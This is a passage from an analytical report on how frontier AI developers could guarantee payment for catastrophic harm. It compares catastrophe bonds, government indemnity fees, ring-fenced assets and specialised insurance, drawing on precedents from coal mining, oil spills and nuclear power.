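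An assessor should also check where the released money goes. If it goes to the developer and the developer goes bankrupt, its banks and suppliers might be able to claim part of it. Paying the money into a trust for the victims would avoid this. The money also needs to be invested safely until it is released. In 2008, four catastrophe bonds got into trouble without any hurricane or earthquake, because the bank Lehman Brothers had guaranteed the value of their collateral and then failed.

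Investors may dislike AI bonds because an AI catastrophe, unlike most hurricanes, would probably also bring down the technology shares they own. AI Frontiers replies that investors could offset this loss by betting against technology shares. That protection costs money, so they would probably ask for a higher coupon. AI Frontiers also argues that if the bonds didn't sell at all, this would at least suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume.

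### Charging developers for a government guarantee

Governments often pay after disasters that private insurers won't cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that governments can't credibly refuse to help, so they already bear part of the risk from AI for free. He proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run in return for its promise to cover harm that nobody else could insure. If experts thought a run had a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of such harm, a fee equal to the expected cost would be $100 million.

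Existing schemes have priced risk much more crudely. The US government set nuclear operators' indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the government still promises up to $500 million in indemnity, according to the American Nuclear Society.

Trout would estimate the risk by asking experts, including the developers themselves. Developers have an obvious reason to say that the risk is low. He would therefore reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Its basic score is

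log(actual share giving an answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 40% of experts say that the risk exceeds 0.1%, but the group predicted that 25% would. That answer scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47 using natural logarithms, while the opposite answer scores −0.22. Experts who privately think the risk is high tend to expect that answer to be more common than other experts do, so they have a reason to answer honestly if they believe most others will too.

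To protect the survey, Trout would ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee, make most respondents independent experts, and fine companies that coordinate their answers. These safeguards seem sensible, but he acknowledges the method needs more testing. Frontier AI would be a hard first case, because nobody can check the experts' estimates against a record of past catastrophes.

The fees would not build up a fund for victims, because Trout wants to spend them on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research. For the research, the government would add to developers' contributions by a formula that favours projects with many backers:

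total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government paid $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

Victims would therefore depend on the government's ability to tax and borrow. That makes a government promise the strongest of the five for a claim of $200 billion or more, as long as the law sets the limit that high. Trout notes that no government could compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroyed society.

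### Requiring developers to keep enough money

The simplest rule would require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. In the first section's example, a developer with $20 billion skipped a $0.5 billion precaution that it would have bought if it had $50 billion to lose. A $50 billion minimum would lead it to buy the precaution, without an insurer, a bond or a survey.

But other creditors could also claim money held in the company's ordinary accounts, and in the earlier bankruptcy example the victims held only a ninth of the unsecured claims. A minimum-asset rule therefore needs ring-fenced funds, such as an escrow account that only accident victims can claim from. The money also has to be available when it is needed. A nuclear owner that uses its own assets in place of insurance has to file three years of audited accounts, plus statements no more than 90 days old.

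Economic theory doesn't settle whether a minimum-asset rule works better than compulsory insurance. In models Trout cites, minimum assets may work better if the company mostly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance may work better if the company mostly controls its size. A frontier developer controls both, since testing a model before release makes an accident less likely and limiting which systems an agent can reach makes an accident smaller.

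Evans and Gilpatric's model, in which a company can fail through either liability or low profits, gives a different reason for doubt. A developer with $50 billion in escrow has more to lose from an accident, which encourages care, but it can't use that money to survive a bad year. If low profits are the greater danger, the rule could make the developer spend less on safety.

Trout uses their work but puts more weight on problems that setting money aside would do little to solve, including the shortage of shared safety research. He therefore thinks a mandate would lose most of its potential if developers could meet it simply by holding assets. His objection is about prevention, though, and ring-fenced assets would still compensate victims.

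### Lessons from mines, oil spills and old reactors

Older industries have long had to guarantee funding for obligations that continue after their profits end. Under a 1977 US law, a coal company has to post a bond before it opens a surface mine. The regulator sets the amount at what the state would have to pay someone else to restore the land. The regulator releases the bond in stages as the company restores the land, which gives the company a reason to finish.

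Ships above a certain size need a certificate of financial responsibility before they can use US waters. The owner usually gets one by showing that an insurer or other guarantor will pay for an oil spill up to the legal limit, and victims can claim directly from the guarantor. Owners of offshore oil wells also have to prove that they can pay, but the amounts are modest. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill, the most federal rules required was $150 million. BP's total bill was more than 400 times that, and victims were fortunate that BP could pay it.

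The United States also has a trust fund for oil spills, financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout thinks funds like this do nothing to encourage care, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. He would accept one only alongside strict regulation.

Owners of nuclear plants must set aside money to dismantle their reactors, usually in a trust outside their control. They report the balance to the regulator at least every two years. But the funds can lose value. After the 2008 financial crisis, the regulator asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls. The owners generally had years or decades to make up the difference, but an AI developer might not.

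Coal mining offers the most useful warning for AI. The 1977 law let some large companies self-bond, which meant promising to pay for restoring their mines without an outside guarantee. To qualify, a company had to pass tests of its financial strength. In May 2015, Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy that August. Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, which had also self-bonded, filed for bankruptcy within the next nine months.

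Wyoming settled for priority claims of $61 million against Alpha's $411 million of self-bonds and $75 million against Arch's $486 million. The state therefore had firm protection for only about 15% of each amount during the bankruptcies. The companies or their successors later replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees, but the self-bonds had failed when the state needed them. Falling demand and low coal prices had weakened both the companies and their promises, and a company that could no longer pass the financial test could hardly afford a replacement bond.

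A self-guarantee from an AI developer would be even weaker if it depended on market value. At its offering price, Anthropic would pass almost any test based on the value of its shares, but a serious accident could destroy most of that value within days. A guarantee from the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets are mainly OpenAI shares, would have the same weakness. A regulator that accepted self-guarantees could reduce this risk by counting only cash and government bonds, and by requiring outside security long before the company failed the test.

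The mining and reactor rules could also serve as a model for funding safety work that has to continue after a developer fails. Someone would need to guard the model weights, keep watching for misuse and answer reports of accidents. If that cost $200 million a year for three years, the developer could put $600 million into a trust, and the trustee could hire another company to do the work. The developer would have to fund the trust while it was financially healthy, because US bankruptcy courts can sometimes reverse payments that a company made shortly before it failed.

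### Whether insurers make their customers safer

An insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to prevent accidents, but it needs to know how. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers mostly didn't know how to prevent attacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than data breaches, so insurers lacked figures on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. After an unexpected wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

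Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how well a company had set up its defences, and they were reluctant to inspect more closely for fear of losing customers. They mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. Some of the lawyers that insurers supplied after an attack discouraged investigators from recording which defences had been in place, because the other side might use the record in court.

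Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for many AI systems, except where accidents are frequent and visible, as with self-driving cars. Experts don't agree on which safeguards work, and insurers may never learn that an attacker used AI. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers would probably help developers avoid paying for harm without making the harm less likely, and that lawmakers should first require companies to report risks and incidents.

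Trout replies that insurers can control risk even when they price it crudely. A premium based on the scale of a developer's operations gives the developer a reason to release fewer risky products, though not to make each one safer. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use a second login step.

Trout also defends cyber insurers' pricing. The NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion in 2017, yet they paid out only about 32% of that year's premiums. He attributes the later ransomware losses largely to the pandemic. But these figures show only that insurers charged enough overall, not that any customer became safer, and Trout himself says they reveal little about how accurately insurers priced individual customers.

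Trout's stronger evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on its findings. Reactor owners also have a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. Trout reports that the institute once got a utility's two top executives removed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the executives had ignored.

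These examples share conditions that cyber insurance lacks. A single insurer doesn't have to worry that customers will leave for a less demanding rival or that competitors will copy its safety research. It also has a few very large policies, each big enough to justify a visit from an engineer. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. He adds that strict liability helps, because under a negligence rule a single insurer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low.

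The mixed evidence from other industries fits this account. Trout finds that insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance for large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. He also cites Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which studied a rule that made Texas oil and gas producers insure or post bonds. About 6% of producers left the market at once. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Pollution then fell sharply, but production at the largest fifth of companies didn't change. A similar rule for AI might therefore affect small developers more than Anthropic or Google.

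Trout is largely describing a different kind of insurance from Schwarcz and Wolff. The policies that developers can buy today come from competing insurers, have small limits and often exclude catastrophes, so experience with cyber insurance is the better guide to them. Trout's argument depends on a specialised insurer with billions of dollars at stake, which governments or developers would first have to create. Until they do, a developer's insurance is only weak evidence that its models are safe.

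### What current AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act don't require frontier developers to buy liability insurance or prove that they could pay for an accident. SB 53 moved away from liability altogether. Schwarcz and Wolff quote its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, as saying that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, focused more on liability and SB 53 more on transparency.

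The EU's law requires the organisations that certify certain high-risk AI systems, rather than the developers, to carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability. Rules for particular uses of AI can go further. California, for example, makes companies that test self-driving cars on public roads show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. An assessor should therefore check the rules for each product and state as well as the general AI laws.

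A requirement for frontier developers would also have to be enforceable. Nuclear plant owners keep their insurance because the regulator can take away their licence, but US developers don't generally need a licence to train or release a model. A law could instead forbid them from starting a large training run without proof of financial security, with fines high enough to matter to a company that earns $68 billion a year.

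Lenders and large customers can demand security without such a law. A hospital group could refuse to sign a contract until the developer gave it a $50 million letter of credit, which a bank would pay if a court found the developer liable. That would protect the hospitals even if the developer went bankrupt. It would not protect people who have no contract with the developer, so they depend on lawmakers to require security for them.
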